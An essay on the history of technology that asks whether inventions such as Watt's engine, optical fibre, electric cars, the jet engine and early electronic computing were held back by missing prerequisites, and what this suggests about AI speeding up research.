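It is hard to know whether all the parts of an invention were available earlier. The bicycle is a popular example of a late invention, because craftsmen had been making wheels and wooden frames for centuries before Karl von Drais built a steerable two-wheeler in 1817. His machine had no pedals, so riders pushed it along with their feet. The bicycles that became popular in the 1890s had steel tubes, ball bearings, a chain and air-filled tyres, which nobody could have bought cheaply in 1817. So the bicycle that people wanted may have appeared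 about as soon as it could, even though Drais's machine came late.

### Missing failures and hindsight

Historians usually study technologies that succeeded, and this biases the sufficiency test in particular. Suppose that on 40 occasions someone supplied the part that a technology supposedly lacked, and that the technology took off on 10 of them. Historians write about all 10 successes, but only three of the 30 failures leave enough records to study. A historian who examines every known case will find that supplying the part worked 10 times out of 13, or 77% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

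One remedy is to study ideas that more than one team had. Michaël Bikard, writing in INSEAD Knowledge, argues that these "idea twins" can show what could have succeeded but did not. If two teams have the same idea and only one turns it into a product, the idea was not sufficient, and comparing the teams may reveal what else was necessary. Bikard's method looks for pairs of papers that other scientists repeatedly cite side by side, and Clancy reports that it found 10,927 such pairs in a medical database. The method still misses ideas that nobody published.

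Hindsight causes a different error. A historian who starts from a finished maser can trace each part back to its origin, which makes the list of prerequisites look obvious. Physicists before Townes had no such list, only many instruments and theories, most of which turned out to be irrelevant to the maser. People who now list what a Mars settlement requires are in the same position as those physicists.

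The foresight test is especially prone to this error. If 100 engineers each guess at random which of ten parts is holding a technology back, about ten will be right, and a historian can cite any of them as evidence of foresight. A fair test also has to count the roughly 90 who were wrong.

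## Seven inventions and what held them back

James Watt worked out the idea for his steam engine in 1765, but his first commercial engines did not run until 1776. The usual explanation is that nobody could bore a cylinder accurately enough. People tell similar stories about the laser, the electric car, the aeroplane, Charles Babbage's calculating machines, the jet engine and the electric factory. The five tests support some of these stories much better than others.

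### Watt's steam engine

The Newcomen engine, which pumped water out of mines for most of the eighteenth century, let steam into a cylinder and then cooled the steam with a spray of water. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and air pressure pushed the piston down. Each stroke also cooled the cylinder, and reheating the metal used up much of the steam for the next stroke. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so his cylinder stayed hot and his engine burned less than half as much coal.

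Watt's engine kept its cylinder hot, so it needed a much tighter piston than Newcomen's. Newcomen's builders sealed the gap around the piston with a layer of water on top, but in Watt's engine the water would have cooled the cylinder. The Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles says that Watt used a hammered cylinder in 1765 because nobody in Glasgow could bore even a simple one (passage reproduced by the New Zealand text archive NZETC).

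The engineer John Smeaton had a mill for boring large cylinders, but its cutting head had no proper support and sagged under its own weight. It cut mainly along the bottom, so workers bored each cylinder four times, giving it a quarter-turn between cuts. Even then, the bore was neither circular nor straight, according to the Science Museum Group's *Working model of Smeaton's boring mill, 1770*.

The ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a method for casting and boring cannon in 1774, according to History of Information. About a year later he built a mill for boring engine cylinders, with a cutting bar that ran through the cylinder and was supported at both ends. Watt told Smeaton that Wilkinson could bore a cylinder 72 inches wide with an error no greater than the thickness of a thin sixpence, which is less than a millimetre in 1.8 metres.

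The first commercial engines followed within about a year, which suggests that cylinder boring had been the bottleneck. The Science Museum Group's *C I Boring bar of boring head* says the engine's success depended entirely on a steam-tight fit between piston and cylinder. But Watt's circumstances had also changed. His first backer went bankrupt in 1773, and Watt had been surveying canals for a living. Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer with money and skilled metalworkers, then became his partner. We therefore can't tell from the short gap how much Wilkinson's mill contributed and how much Boulton's support did.

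Mine owners who had cheap coal could also keep using Newcomen engines. Accurate boring was therefore a prerequisite for a large engine of Watt's design, but not for pumping mines by steam. Gun-making had paid for some of the earlier improvements in boring, and Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry, says that demand for engine cylinders then stimulated the major advances. On the direction test, this somewhat supports the view that technologies advance together.

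### The laser and the glass fibre

Theodore Maiman demonstrated the first laser in 1960. Light has a frequency about a hundred thousand times that of the microwaves then used for telephone links, so a laser beam could in principle carry vastly more calls. Yet lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, at first refused to patent the laser. According to Rosenberg's 1996 essay *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, they argued that light waves had never been important to communications. To see the laser's value, they would have had to imagine a glass fibre far clearer than any that existed.

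Engineers tried hard to do without such a fibre. Charles Kao worked on the problem at Standard Telecommunications Laboratories in England and later won a Nobel Prize for it. In *Sand from Centuries Past*, Kao (2009) describes sending a laser beam through a row of lenses 100 metres apart. The beam wandered outside the lenses even on still nights. According to the optics society Optica, Bell Labs spent the 1960s working on hollow buried light guides and expected to install pipes for very short radio waves before those.

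In 1966 Kao and his colleague George Hockham argued that most of the light was lost to impurities, mainly iron, rather than to the glass itself, and that a purer glass might lose as little as 20 decibels per kilometre. Every 10 decibels of loss cuts the light to a tenth, so small changes in the loss per kilometre greatly affect how far a signal can travel.

| Glass | Loss per kilometre | Distance at which 1% of the light is left |
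|---|---|---|
| Best glass in 1966 | 200 dB | 100 m |
| Kao and Hockham's target | 20 dB | 1 km |
| Corning's fibre, 1970 | 17 dB | 1.2 km |
| Corning's fibre, 1972 | 4 dB | 5 km |
| Best fibre, 1979 | 0.2 dB | 100 km |

The target loss of 20 decibels per kilometre was hard even to measure. Kao's samples were about 20 centimetres long and would absorb less than 0.1% of the light at that rate, while surface effects could easily cause ten times as much loss. His team built its own instruments and found a sample that lost only 5 decibels per kilometre, which he says changed researchers' minds.

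The American company Corning made the first fibre to meet the target. One of its scientists had brought the idea back from Britain in June 1966. Optica says he was carrying a request from the British military, while Hecht, in *The Breakthrough Birth of Low-Loss Fiber Optics*, says he picked it up at the Post Office's research laboratory. In both accounts, Corning started work on the fibre because someone wanted to send messages by light, so demand for optical communication clearly helped create it. Corning already had a suitable material, fused silica, which it had developed to withstand high temperatures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Charles Kao Beat Bell Labs to the Fiber-Optic Revolution*.

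The first commercial systems came in 1976, six years after the fibre. Besides the fibre, engineers needed small lasers that ran continuously at room temperature, which Optica's *Timeline of Innovation Milestones* also dates to 1970. Rosenberg reports that the best transatlantic cable in 1966 carried 138 conversations at once. The first transatlantic fibre cable, installed in 1988, could carry 40,000.

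Kao's work is good evidence that thinking can remove a bottleneck. He and a small team showed, mostly by calculation and careful measurement, that a problem many experts considered hopeless was difficult but solvable. But Corning's chemists still had to purify the glass and draw it into fibre, and they didn't succeed until four years after Kao's paper.

### The electric car

Around 1900, roughly a third of the cars on American roads were electric. They were quiet and needed no hand crank, but they could not go far between charges. Thomas Edison thought the battery was the problem and spent most of the next decade on a nickel-iron one. It was durable but expensive, and it did not save the electric car. Petrol cars improved faster, and in 1912 they gained an electric starter motor, which removed one of the electric car's main advantages.

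Edison was right to work on the battery. A car that uses 0.15 kilowatt-hours per kilometre needs a 60 kilowatt-hour battery to travel 400 kilometres on one charge. Lead-acid batteries store about 35 watt-hours per kilogram, so one that size would weigh 1.7 tonnes, more than many complete cars. Sony's first lithium-ion cells stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram and would have weighed 750 kilograms. Good cells today store about 250 watt-hours per kilogram and would weigh 240 kilograms.

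Sony began selling those first cells in 1991 for video cameras. Some of the early research had been meant for cars. Stanley Whittingham built a rechargeable lithium battery at the oil company Exxon in the 1970s, when people feared that oil would run short, but Exxon gave up the project. Buyers of cameras, phones and laptops then paid for two decades of improvement, because they would accept a high price per unit of energy for a very small battery. Tesla's first car, the Roadster of 2008, ran on 6,831 cells of a type made for laptops.

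Sony's 1991 lithium-ion battery was not the one car makers needed, which helps explain why the Roadster came seventeen years later. Even in 2010, lithium-ion packs cost about $1,100 per kilowatt-hour, so a 60 kilowatt-hour car battery alone would have cost $66,000. By 2023 the average price had fallen to about $140 per kilowatt-hour, or $8,400 for the same battery. In 2024, about one in five new cars sold worldwide was electric or a plug-in hybrid.

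Car makers' orders caused much of the later fall in battery prices, so electric cars did help improve the batteries they needed, but only after another industry had made them nearly good enough. Electric cars needed better batteries to replace petrol cars on long trips. Governments also subsidised electric cars and set emissions rules that pushed companies to sell them, so there is no clean test of whether better batteries alone would have been enough.

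### Powered flight

In December 1903 Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had the best aircraft engine in the world, but the aircraft it powered could not fly. He had flown unmanned steam-powered models for more than half a mile in 1896, and the War Department gave him $50,000 to build one that could carry a person. His assistant Charles Manly developed a petrol engine for it that produced 52 horsepower and weighed about 207 pounds with its cooling water, or about 4 pounds per horsepower.

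Langley's team launched the aircraft from the roof of a houseboat on 7 October and 8 December, with Manly on board. Both times it fell into the Potomac River.

Nine days after the second attempt, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four flights in North Carolina. The longest lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. Their engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds. At 15 pounds per horsepower, it was nearly four times as heavy for its power as Manly's.

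Wilbur Wright, by contrast, told engineers in Chicago in 1901 that wings and engines were already good enough to begin with, and that the remaining difficulty was balancing and steering in the air. Otto Lilienthal, the most experienced glider pilot of the time, had died in 1896 after losing control. Wilbur and his brother Orville therefore learned to fly first, making hundreds of glides in 1902 with a machine whose wings the pilot could twist to keep it level. They added an engine the following year. They also tested small wings in a homemade wind tunnel, because published figures for lift had misled them.

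Langley's aircraft gave its pilot no direct way to correct a roll, and Manly had never flown. Poor control may not have caused his crashes, since the machine broke up or dropped at launch before he could do much, but they show that a superb engine was not enough. Hiram Maxim had learned something similar in 1894, when his enormous steam-powered machine lifted off its guide rails and was wrecked.

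Powered flight required an engine, but by 1903 the engine was no longer the bottleneck. Car makers had improved petrol engines so much that the Wrights' mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built theirs in about six weeks. The missing skill was control, which no other industry could supply. For the broader purpose of carrying a person through the air under power, the airship was a substitute. Alberto Santos-Dumont had steered one round the Eiffel Tower in 1901, but it was slow and could carry very little.

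### Babbage's Difference Engine

Charles Babbage wanted to replace the people who calculated mathematical tables by hand, because they made mistakes. His Difference Engines were designed to calculate the tables using only addition. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences always grow by 2. To find the next square, the machine adds 2 to 7 to get 9, then adds 9 to 16 to get 25. Longer chains of differences produce more complicated tables.

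The British government spent about £17,000 on the first engine. Work stopped in 1833 after Babbage quarrelled with his engineer, Joseph Clement, and the government abandoned the project in 1842. Babbage designed a simpler machine, Difference Engine No. 2, between 1847 and 1849, but nobody built it in his lifetime. Many later writers concluded that Victorian workshops could not make the parts accurately enough.

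The Science Museum in London tested this explanation by building No. 2. Its engineers measured surviving parts from the first engine, chose similar metals and kept to tolerances that Clement could have reached. They finished the calculating section in 1991 and the printer about a decade later. The complete machine has about 8,000 parts, weighs about five tonnes and works with 31-digit numbers. The design was sound, although the builders had to correct some mistakes in Babbage's drawings.

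Babbage therefore already had the precision he needed, which leaves money, management and demand as explanations. The experience of Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, suggests that demand was weak. In 1853 they completed a cruder difference engine that worked, though not very reliably. They sold one to an observatory in New York State and the British government bought another, but hardly anyone else wanted one because people calculating by hand were a good enough substitute.

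Even for No. 2, the museum's result shows only that Victorian workers could have made the parts accurately enough, not that they could have done so at an affordable cost. The museum's suppliers used modern machine tools to make thousands of nearly identical parts, whereas Victorian workers would have needed to do far more fitting by hand.

It is much weaker evidence about the Analytical Engine, the programmable machine that Babbage began designing in 1834. This machine would have had a separate store for numbers and taken its instructions from punched cards. It would also have needed many more parts, all working together for long periods without jamming. Babbage kept changing the plans and never settled on a final version. Nobody has built the machine, so the claim that it was feasible in the 1840s remains untested.

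### The aircraft gas turbine

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and shoots the hot gas out of the back. On its way out, the gas turns a turbine that drives the compressor. The compressor uses so much of the turbine's power that small losses in each can leave nothing over:

net work = (turbine efficiency × ideal turbine work) − (ideal compressor work ÷ compressor efficiency)

Suppose a jet engine's turbine would ideally produce 100 units of work and its compressor would use 50. If both are 65% efficient, the turbine produces 65 units but the compressor needs 77, so the engine is 12 units short and cannot keep itself turning. If both are 80% efficient, the turbine produces 80 units and the compressor needs 62.5, which leaves 17.5. In *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, Whittle (1945) recalls that most people expected his compressor to be about 65% efficient, while he had assumed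 80%.

Frank Whittle was a young British air force officer when he applied for a patent for a jet engine in January 1930. He thought other engineers were wrong to treat the poor efficiency of existing machines as permanent. He also saw that flight would help, because cold air at high altitude is easier to compress and an aircraft's own speed does some of the compressing.

Experts had reasons to doubt the jet engine. In 1923, according to NASA's history of its engine laboratory (2023), Edgar Buckingham of the US National Bureau of Standards found that a jet would burn five times as much fuel as a propeller engine at 250 miles per hour, then about the top speed of any aircraft. The British Air Ministry turned Whittle down because the practical difficulties seemed too great. In March 1937 another official report concluded that jets were uncompetitive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.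 Whittle's engine first ran the following month, though it often raced out of control.

A lack of money had delayed Frank Whittle more than the limits of technology. Investors put up their first £2,000 in 1936, and he ordered his jet engine that June. It ran ten months later, but it fell far short of his targets and took years more work. Hans von Ohain, the jet's other inventor, had a rich backer, the German aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel. Von Ohain's engine powered the first jet flight on 27 August 1939.

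Rosenberg uses the jet engine as an example of a failed forecast. He writes that in 1940 the US National Academy of Sciences formed a committee to assess gas turbines for aircraft. The committee expected them to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against just over one pound for piston engines. Within a year, he adds, a British turbine weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

The story is partly wrong. The committee was studying ships, as the title of the National Academy of Sciences' *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940) shows. According to Simpson and Sawyer's *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion* (1950), it recommended building and testing a gas turbine for the navy. But it did judge the gas turbine "in its present state" hardly feasible for aeroplanes, mainly because of weight, as quoted in MIT's *Early Gas Turbine History*. Ohain's engine had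 flown ten months earlier, but in secret.

The committee was badly wrong about aircraft, but the ratio of 15 to 0.4 does not measure its error exactly. Rosenberg took the weights from a 1977 book that cited a navy bulletin. If the British engine was a turbojet, its horsepower also depends on the aircraft's speed, since one pound of thrust amounts to one horsepower at 375 miles per hour and two at 750.

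Much of the technology for the jet engine came from piston engines. These lose power in thin air, so aircraft makers had added superchargers, compressors that force more air into the cylinders. Whittle and Ohain both chose a type of compressor already common in superchargers. In the United States, General Electric had developed alloys for turbines driven by hot exhaust gas. Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born* says the company therefore had two-thirds of a turbojet and lacked only the combustion chamber. Whittle had got help with combustion from a firm that made oil burners.

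American officials then made a different mistake. When they set up a committee on jet propulsion in 1941, they left out the aircraft engine makers, who had a stake in piston engines, and invited makers of steam turbines. These companies chose a compressor with many rows of blades, similar to the compressors in their industrial machines. This design was better in the long run but much harder to build, and blades broke off in tests. NASA reports that only one of the three companies' designs flew before the war ended.

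Piston engines were at first still a good substitute for jet engines. The first American jet fighter, which flew in 1942 with engines based on Whittle's, reached about 410 miles per hour, slower than the best piston-engined fighters.

### Electric factories

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to every machine. Owners arranged the work on several floors around the engine. Power stations were operating in New York and London by the early 1880s. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's summary of a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David.

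David argues that factories got the full benefit of electricity only when their owners reorganised them. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the drive shafts. Later they used "group drive", in which each motor ran several machines. With "unit drive", each machine had its own motor, so owners could remove the shafts. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, place machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the rest.

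*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) concludes that electric drive reduced the energy needed to run machines, but that getting more output from the same workers and equipment mattered more. An owner who saw a motor only as a cheaper steam engine would have missed most of its value.

The gains came in the 1920s. For about three decades before that, US manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. From 1919 to 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

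David and Wright credit expensive labour as well as electricity. War and new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade before, which gave companies another reason to use labour more efficiently. Thirteen of the 14 main groups of industries improved faster than in the previous decade. This suggests a common cause, but it could be either cheap power or expensive labour, since both affected every group. The best evidence for electricity's role is that industries which electrified more tended to get more output from their buildings and machines.

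These gains came forty years after the first power stations, and people who expect AI to raise productivity slowly often cite that delay. But electricity became much cheaper for factories only after about 1914, when large regional power companies grew. Measured from then, the delay was closer to five or ten years, and the First World War took up part of it.

Old buildings account for some of the remaining delay. Few owners would tear down a working factory to save on belts and shafts. Rosenberg, quoting David, notes that the early users were mainly new industries building their first factories, such as electrical machinery. Older industries often didn't adopt electric power until their buildings wore out. AI would face a similar delay wherever companies must replace expensive buildings or equipment to benefit from it, and a shorter one where it runs on computers they already have.

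David used this history in *Computer and Dynamo* to argue that computers might also take decades to raise measured productivity. American productivity growth did speed up in the late 1990s, though it slowed again within about ten years.

### What the seven cases have in common

| Invention and supposed missing part | Timing | Substitutes | Was the part sufficient? | Direction | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
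| Watt's engine: accurate boring | about 1 year | Newcomen engines, which burned more coal | unclear, since Boulton's support came too | guns first, then engine orders | Watt was right |
| Laser communication: clear fibre | 6 years | copper cables and microwaves | no, it also needed better lasers | demand helped create the fibre | Kao was right; many experts thought the glass impossible |
| Electric car: better battery | 17 years to the Roadster | petrol cars | not at the early price | electronics first, then cars | Edison was right, but too hopeful |
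| Powered flight: control | about 1 year after the 1902 glider | airships | no, it also needed an engine | the Wrights solved it themselves | Langley was wrong, the Wrights right |
| Difference Engine: precision | already available | human calculators | no | demand was weak | later writers were wrong |
| Jet engine: efficient compressor and turbine | about 2 years from Ohain's first run to flight | piston engines | no, it also needed better combustion | piston aircraft had paid for similar parts | critics saw the obstacle but overrated it |
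| Electric factory: electric power | 40 years from power stations, 5 to 10 from cheap power | steam | no, it also needed new layouts | lighting was the first big market | many owners missed the main benefit |

In five of the seven cases, the machine lacked something essential: an accurate cylinder, clear glass, a light battery, a means of control, or an efficient compressor and turbine. In the other two, Babbage and the factory owners already had the part that supposedly held them back. But in all seven cases, people had another way to achieve the broader purpose, such as pumping a mine or crossing a country. Describing the goal narrowly enough can therefore make almost any input look like a prerequisite.

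People named the wrong obstacle in three cases. Langley worked hardest on the engine, later writers blamed Victorian metalwork, and many factory owners thought that replacing the steam engine was enough. With fibre and the jet engine, critics identified a real obstacle but greatly overestimated how hard it would be to overcome. Only Watt and Edison named the right part without much dispute, and Edison expected to fix it about a century too soon. These cases give more reason to trust engineers' judgment of what is missing than their estimates of how long it will take to develop.

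In three cases, the missing part came largely from another industry. Gun-making supplied the cylinder, glass-making the fibre, and consumer electronics the battery. Other industries also supplied part of what was missing for jets and factories. This makes the order of inventions harder to plan, because the industry that supplies a part may not have the later invention in mind, just as video camera makers in 1991 were not trying to revive the electric car.

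Rosenberg thinks such surprises are normal. New inventions usually start out crude, depend on others that may not exist yet, and end up with uses their inventors never considered. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages between two points, such as ships, and did not think of broadcasting. Rosenberg concludes that governments should spread research money over many possibilities and avoid committing early to one large project. That is a reason to fund AI alongside other technologies rather than put everything into it.

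Seven cases cannot show how often any of this happens. Even in a random sample, finding a real prerequisite in five out of seven cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 29% to 96%. These cases are also famous ones with clear stories, and nearly all ended in success. Rosenberg says he deliberately chose important innovations for his essay, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr replied that anyone can have fun collecting failed predictions.

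A few cases can still refute a rule that allows no exceptions. Langley's engine disproves the idea that a technology will work once its most obvious missing part is excellent, and the Difference Engine disproves the idea that people build a machine as soon as they can.

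## What electronic computers did and did not make possible

Electronic computers are the closest precedent for advanced AI, because they made one kind of mental work, calculation, much faster. Until the 1940s, a "computer" was usually a person who calculated for a living. The US Army's electronic machine ENIAC, completed in 1945, took thirty seconds to do an artillery calculation that took twelve hours on a hand calculator, according to the Nuclear Museum. Computers became a standard example of a general-purpose technology, but some of what people now do with them was already possible without them.

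Groups of people were a serious substitute for computing machines, however. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, describes a wartime contest at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory between IBM punched-card machines and teams with hand calculators. The teams kept up on the first day but then got tired, while the machines could run for three shifts.

### Weather forecasts

In 1922 the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a method for calculating the weather from the laws of physics. He divided the atmosphere into 12,000 columns and wrote equations for how the air in each would change. He had tested the method on two columns over central Europe while serving as an ambulance driver in France during the First World War.

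Richardson wrote that this took him the best part of six weeks. The meteorologist Peter Lynch thinks two years is more likely, in a chapter that borrows the title of Richardson's book, *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*. Richardson estimated that 32 practised people, each ten times as fast as he was, could calculate a three-hour step for two columns in three hours. Alone, he would have needed 32 × 3 × 10 = 960 hours, or about two years at ten hours a week. By the same estimate, keeping pace with the weather over the whole globe would have taken 6,000 × 32 = 192,000 people. Richardson imagined a "forecast factory" of 64,000, which later analysis found too small, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Lewis Fry Richardson FRS*.

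Richardson's forecast was also badly wrong. It predicted that air pressure would change by 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of normal pressure and roughly a hundred times too much. Air pressure has fast waves that hardly affect the next day's weather, and Richardson had projected a momentary change from these waves six hours ahead. Lynch compares this to watching a wave rise at one metre per second and concluding that the tide will rise 20 kilometres in six hours.

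A fast computer could have corrected Richardson's forecast by taking many short time steps, so that the waves roughly averaged out. For those two columns, he could also have corrected it without a fast computer by smoothing his starting data. When Lynch smoothed the same observations with a modern method, he got realistic rates of change.

The American meteorologist Jule Charney found another solution in 1948 by simplifying the equations to remove the fast waves. *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (Charney, Fjortoft and von Neumann, 1950) reports that the full equations would have needed steps of 15 minutes or less, or nearly 100 steps for a one-day forecast. A simplified equation allowed steps of up to three hours, or eight a day. If every step took equally long, Charney's idea saved as much time as a computer twelve times as fast.

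In the spring of 1950, Charney's team used ENIAC to make four one-day forecasts. Each took about 24 hours to compute, roughly as long as the period it covered. The team called the first forecast uniformly poor, saw several good features in the second and thought the third even better. The fourth was hard to judge because much of the important weather was over the Atlantic, where there were almost no observations. Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, recreated all four and found that they were often no better at predicting pressure patterns than assuming no change. They did better on the slopes between high and low pressure, which drive the wind. The results were encouraging enough that weather services were using computer forecasts within about five years.

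The ENIAC forecasts did not need a computer as a scientific experiment, although Charney and colleagues wrote that their calculations would not have been possible without a high-speed one. One of them, John von Neumann, estimated that a person with a calculator could have repeated the work in five years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 10,000 hours, or 2,500 for each forecast. About 100 people working at any one time, with the work divided perfectly, could therefore have matched ENIAC's 24 hours per forecast.

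Daily forecasting soon needed electronic computers because forecasters wanted more detail. Halving the distance between points on the map quadruples the number of points and usually requires halving the time step too, which makes eight times as much work. Halving the distance three times would have raised the number of people needed from 100 to about 51,000, and their forecast would still have arrived no sooner than the weather.

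### The hydrogen bomb

The first American design for a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, would have used an atomic bomb to ignite hydrogen fuel. Nobody knew whether the fuel would ignite, or keep burning if it did. In 1946 physicists ran a simplified calculation on ENIAC. The results looked promising, mainly because the calculation left out several important effects that the machine was too small to include.

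Hand calculation gave a usable answer to whether the proposed hydrogen bomb would ignite before the electronic computer ENIAC began work on the problem. The mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett started the work in December 1949. Ulam had one assistant and one human computer, according to the *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*. By the end of February they had found that the design needed far more tritium, a rare and expensive form of hydrogen, than its supporters had assumed. A fuller calculation on ENIAC, which took about six months to prepare and began in June, confirmed their finding.

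Working out whether the fuel would keep burning was much harder. In *Teller's Technical Nemeses*, Fitzpatrick reports von Neumann's estimate that 100 people would need four years to do the calculation by hand. She calls computing the bottleneck of the hydrogen bomb project, because without it the physicists could not find out whether the Super would work.

With more computing, the hydrogen bomb's designers would have learned sooner that their design was wrong, but the computing would not have given them the right one. In early 1951 Ulam and the physicist Edward Teller thought of a two-stage design that was also easier to calculate. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, found it about as surprising as the discovery of nuclear fission. *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (Bethe, 1982) lists four requirements for the weapon: an idea, a capable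 team, very good atomic bombs and fast computers. Bethe thought the atomic bombs were perhaps the most important, and says they were not good enough until 1950 or 1951.

Computers then greatly sped up the work. *A Short Account of Los Alamos Theoretical Work on Thermonuclear Weapons, 1946-1950* (Mark, 1974) gives the time needed for one standard calculation of how an atomic bomb's core collapses.

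| Year | Equipment | Time until the result | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | punched-card machines | 3 months | 9 months |
| 1947 | the same machines | 2 months | 5 months |
| 1950 | newer punched-card machines | 1.5 months | 2 months |
| 1952 | MANIAC, an electronic computer | 2 days | 2–3 days |
| 1974 | a later computer | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |

Better methods alone nearly halved the staff time between 1945 and 1947. MANIAC, which Los Alamos had built with hydrogen bomb calculations in mind, then cut the wait from about six weeks to two days. The laboratory did nearly all the calculations for its first full hydrogen bomb test, in November 1952, in a single year. Carson Mark, who led the theoretical division, said the programme would have taken "many more years" without the new machines, but he would not say it would have been impossible.

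Soviet physicists showed that people with desk calculators could do the calculations for a different kind of hydrogen bomb. Samarskii (1996), in *Direct calculation of explosive power*, recalls dividing the work among 30 to 40 people. Their results agreed well with the successful test in 1953, a year before his institute's first computer began work. That bomb was far less powerful than the American one, so it was only a partial substitute. Soviet scientists used the new computer for the more advanced bomb they tested in 1955.

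### Apollo and the early chip industry

NASA also employed human computers. Before John Glenn orbited the Earth in 1962, the mathematician Katherine Johnson spent about a day and a half with a desk calculator checking the electronic computer's figures for his flight. She could do this because engineers had planned the orbit in advance. Once Glenn was in space, controllers needed his position within seconds, and only machines could calculate it that quickly.

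A Moon landing left even less time. The Apollo Guidance Computer on board the lander worked out a new course every two seconds and adjusted the steering ten times a second. Controllers on Earth were too far away to do this by radio. Still, unmanned Soviet and American probes made soft landings in 1966 with much simpler automatic controls. They came down wherever their path took them, whereas Neil Armstrong flew past a field of boulders with the computer's help. The computer was therefore necessary for landing people the way Apollo did, but not for every Moon landing.

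The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) chose integrated circuits, or chips, to keep the Apollo computer small and light. Fairchild Semiconductor was already finishing its first chips when President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing in May 1961, according to the Computer History Museum's *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*. Apollo therefore did not prompt the chip's invention, but it did create early demand. NASA says that by 1963 MIT had used about 60% of the chips then available in the world. The first consumer product with a chip, a hearing-aid amplifier, did not appear until 1964. Apollo's computers used 200,000 chips in total, costing $20 to $30 each, or $4–6 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*.

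This is good evidence that a space programme helped pay for the computing technology it needed, but weaker evidence that chips improved faster as a result. Chips had been on sale for only about a year when MIT chose them, so there is hardly any earlier trend to compare with. The US Air Force was also ordering chips for its Minuteman missiles, and those orders might have kept the young industry going without Apollo.

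### Scanners and unstable aircraft

A CT scanner takes X-ray readings through the body from many angles and calculates a picture of a slice through it. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, built the first one for patients, and doctors used it in 1971. It took 160 readings at each of 180 angles, or 28,800 in all, to make a picture of 80 × 80 squares. Each reading gives only the total absorption along a line, so the scanner has to calculate how much each square contributed.

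The crudest method adds every reading back to the roughly 80 squares along its line, which takes 28,800 × 80 = 2.3 million additions. One person doing 500 additions an hour would need about 4,600 hours to produce one blurred slice. A large team could have done this once as a demonstration, but a hospital that scanned ten patients a day, with six slices each, would have needed nearly 35,000 people working eight-hour days.

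Fast computers were not enough to produce CT scanning. The physicist Allan Cormack published a way to do the calculation it requires in 1963 and 1964, when suitable machines already existed, but almost nobody responded. Someone still had to recognize how doctors could use his method.

Speed matters even more in an unstable aircraft. If a gust lifts the nose of an ordinary aeroplane, its tail tends to push the nose back down. Designers can make a fighter more agile by giving up some of this stability, but then a small disturbance grows by itself. If it doubles every 0.15 seconds, a pilot who takes 0.3 seconds to react will face a disturbance four times as large as the original, and adding more pilots would not shorten the delay. A control system that acts every 0.025 seconds will face a disturbance only about 12% larger than the original.

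The American F-16 first flew in 1974 with such a control system, although early versions used analogue electronics rather than digital computers. Automatic control was a prerequisite for flying very unstable aircraft, but air forces could still have bought stable fighters that turned less sharply.

### When people could replace the machine

These cases suggest a rule. Computing was a prerequisite where people needed answers faster, or in greater volume, than any organised group could supply them. Elsewhere it was an accelerator. For work that people can divide, a rough test is:

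people needed = hours of work by hand ÷ hours available

| Task | Work by hand | Time available | People needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ENIAC forecast | 2,500 hours | 24 hours | about 100 |
| The same forecast, as fast as a computer made it in 1952 | 2,500 hours | 5 minutes | 30,000 |
| The Super's burning problem | 400 working years | 4 years | 100 |
| A day's CT scans at one hospital | 276,000 hours | 8 hours | about 35,000 |
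| Steering a very unstable aircraft | very little | hundredths of a second | no number is enough |

The time available for a calculation matters as much as the amount of work it takes. The deadline is physical when an aircraft is about to tumble or a storm will arrive tomorrow. Governments set the deadline for the hydrogen bomb because they feared one another, and they could have waited. So even where a computer was essential for winning the race, it only sped up the building of the weapon.

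### Cheap calculation and cheap thinking

The rule carries over to AI fairly well where a decision cannot wait. If a machine on Mars starts to slide down a slope, engineers on Earth cannot respond in time, however many are on duty. But most research has no natural deadline. If people take ten years to design a motor that AI could design in one, the motor will work just as well. By this rule, then, AI would speed up most individual inventions but would not be a prerequisite for them. It could still be a prerequisite for a very fast pace of invention overall. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade would take at least 600 times as much research effort, and no government could train 600 times as many scientists.

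When calculation became abundant, other shortages also became apparent, much as the weak-link view would predict if thinking became abundant. Samarskii recalls that once Soviet scientists had a computer, the errors in their arithmetic became smaller than the uncertainty in their data on how materials behave, so they had to improve the data. Charney's team lacked Atlantic observations, which faster arithmetic could not have supplied.

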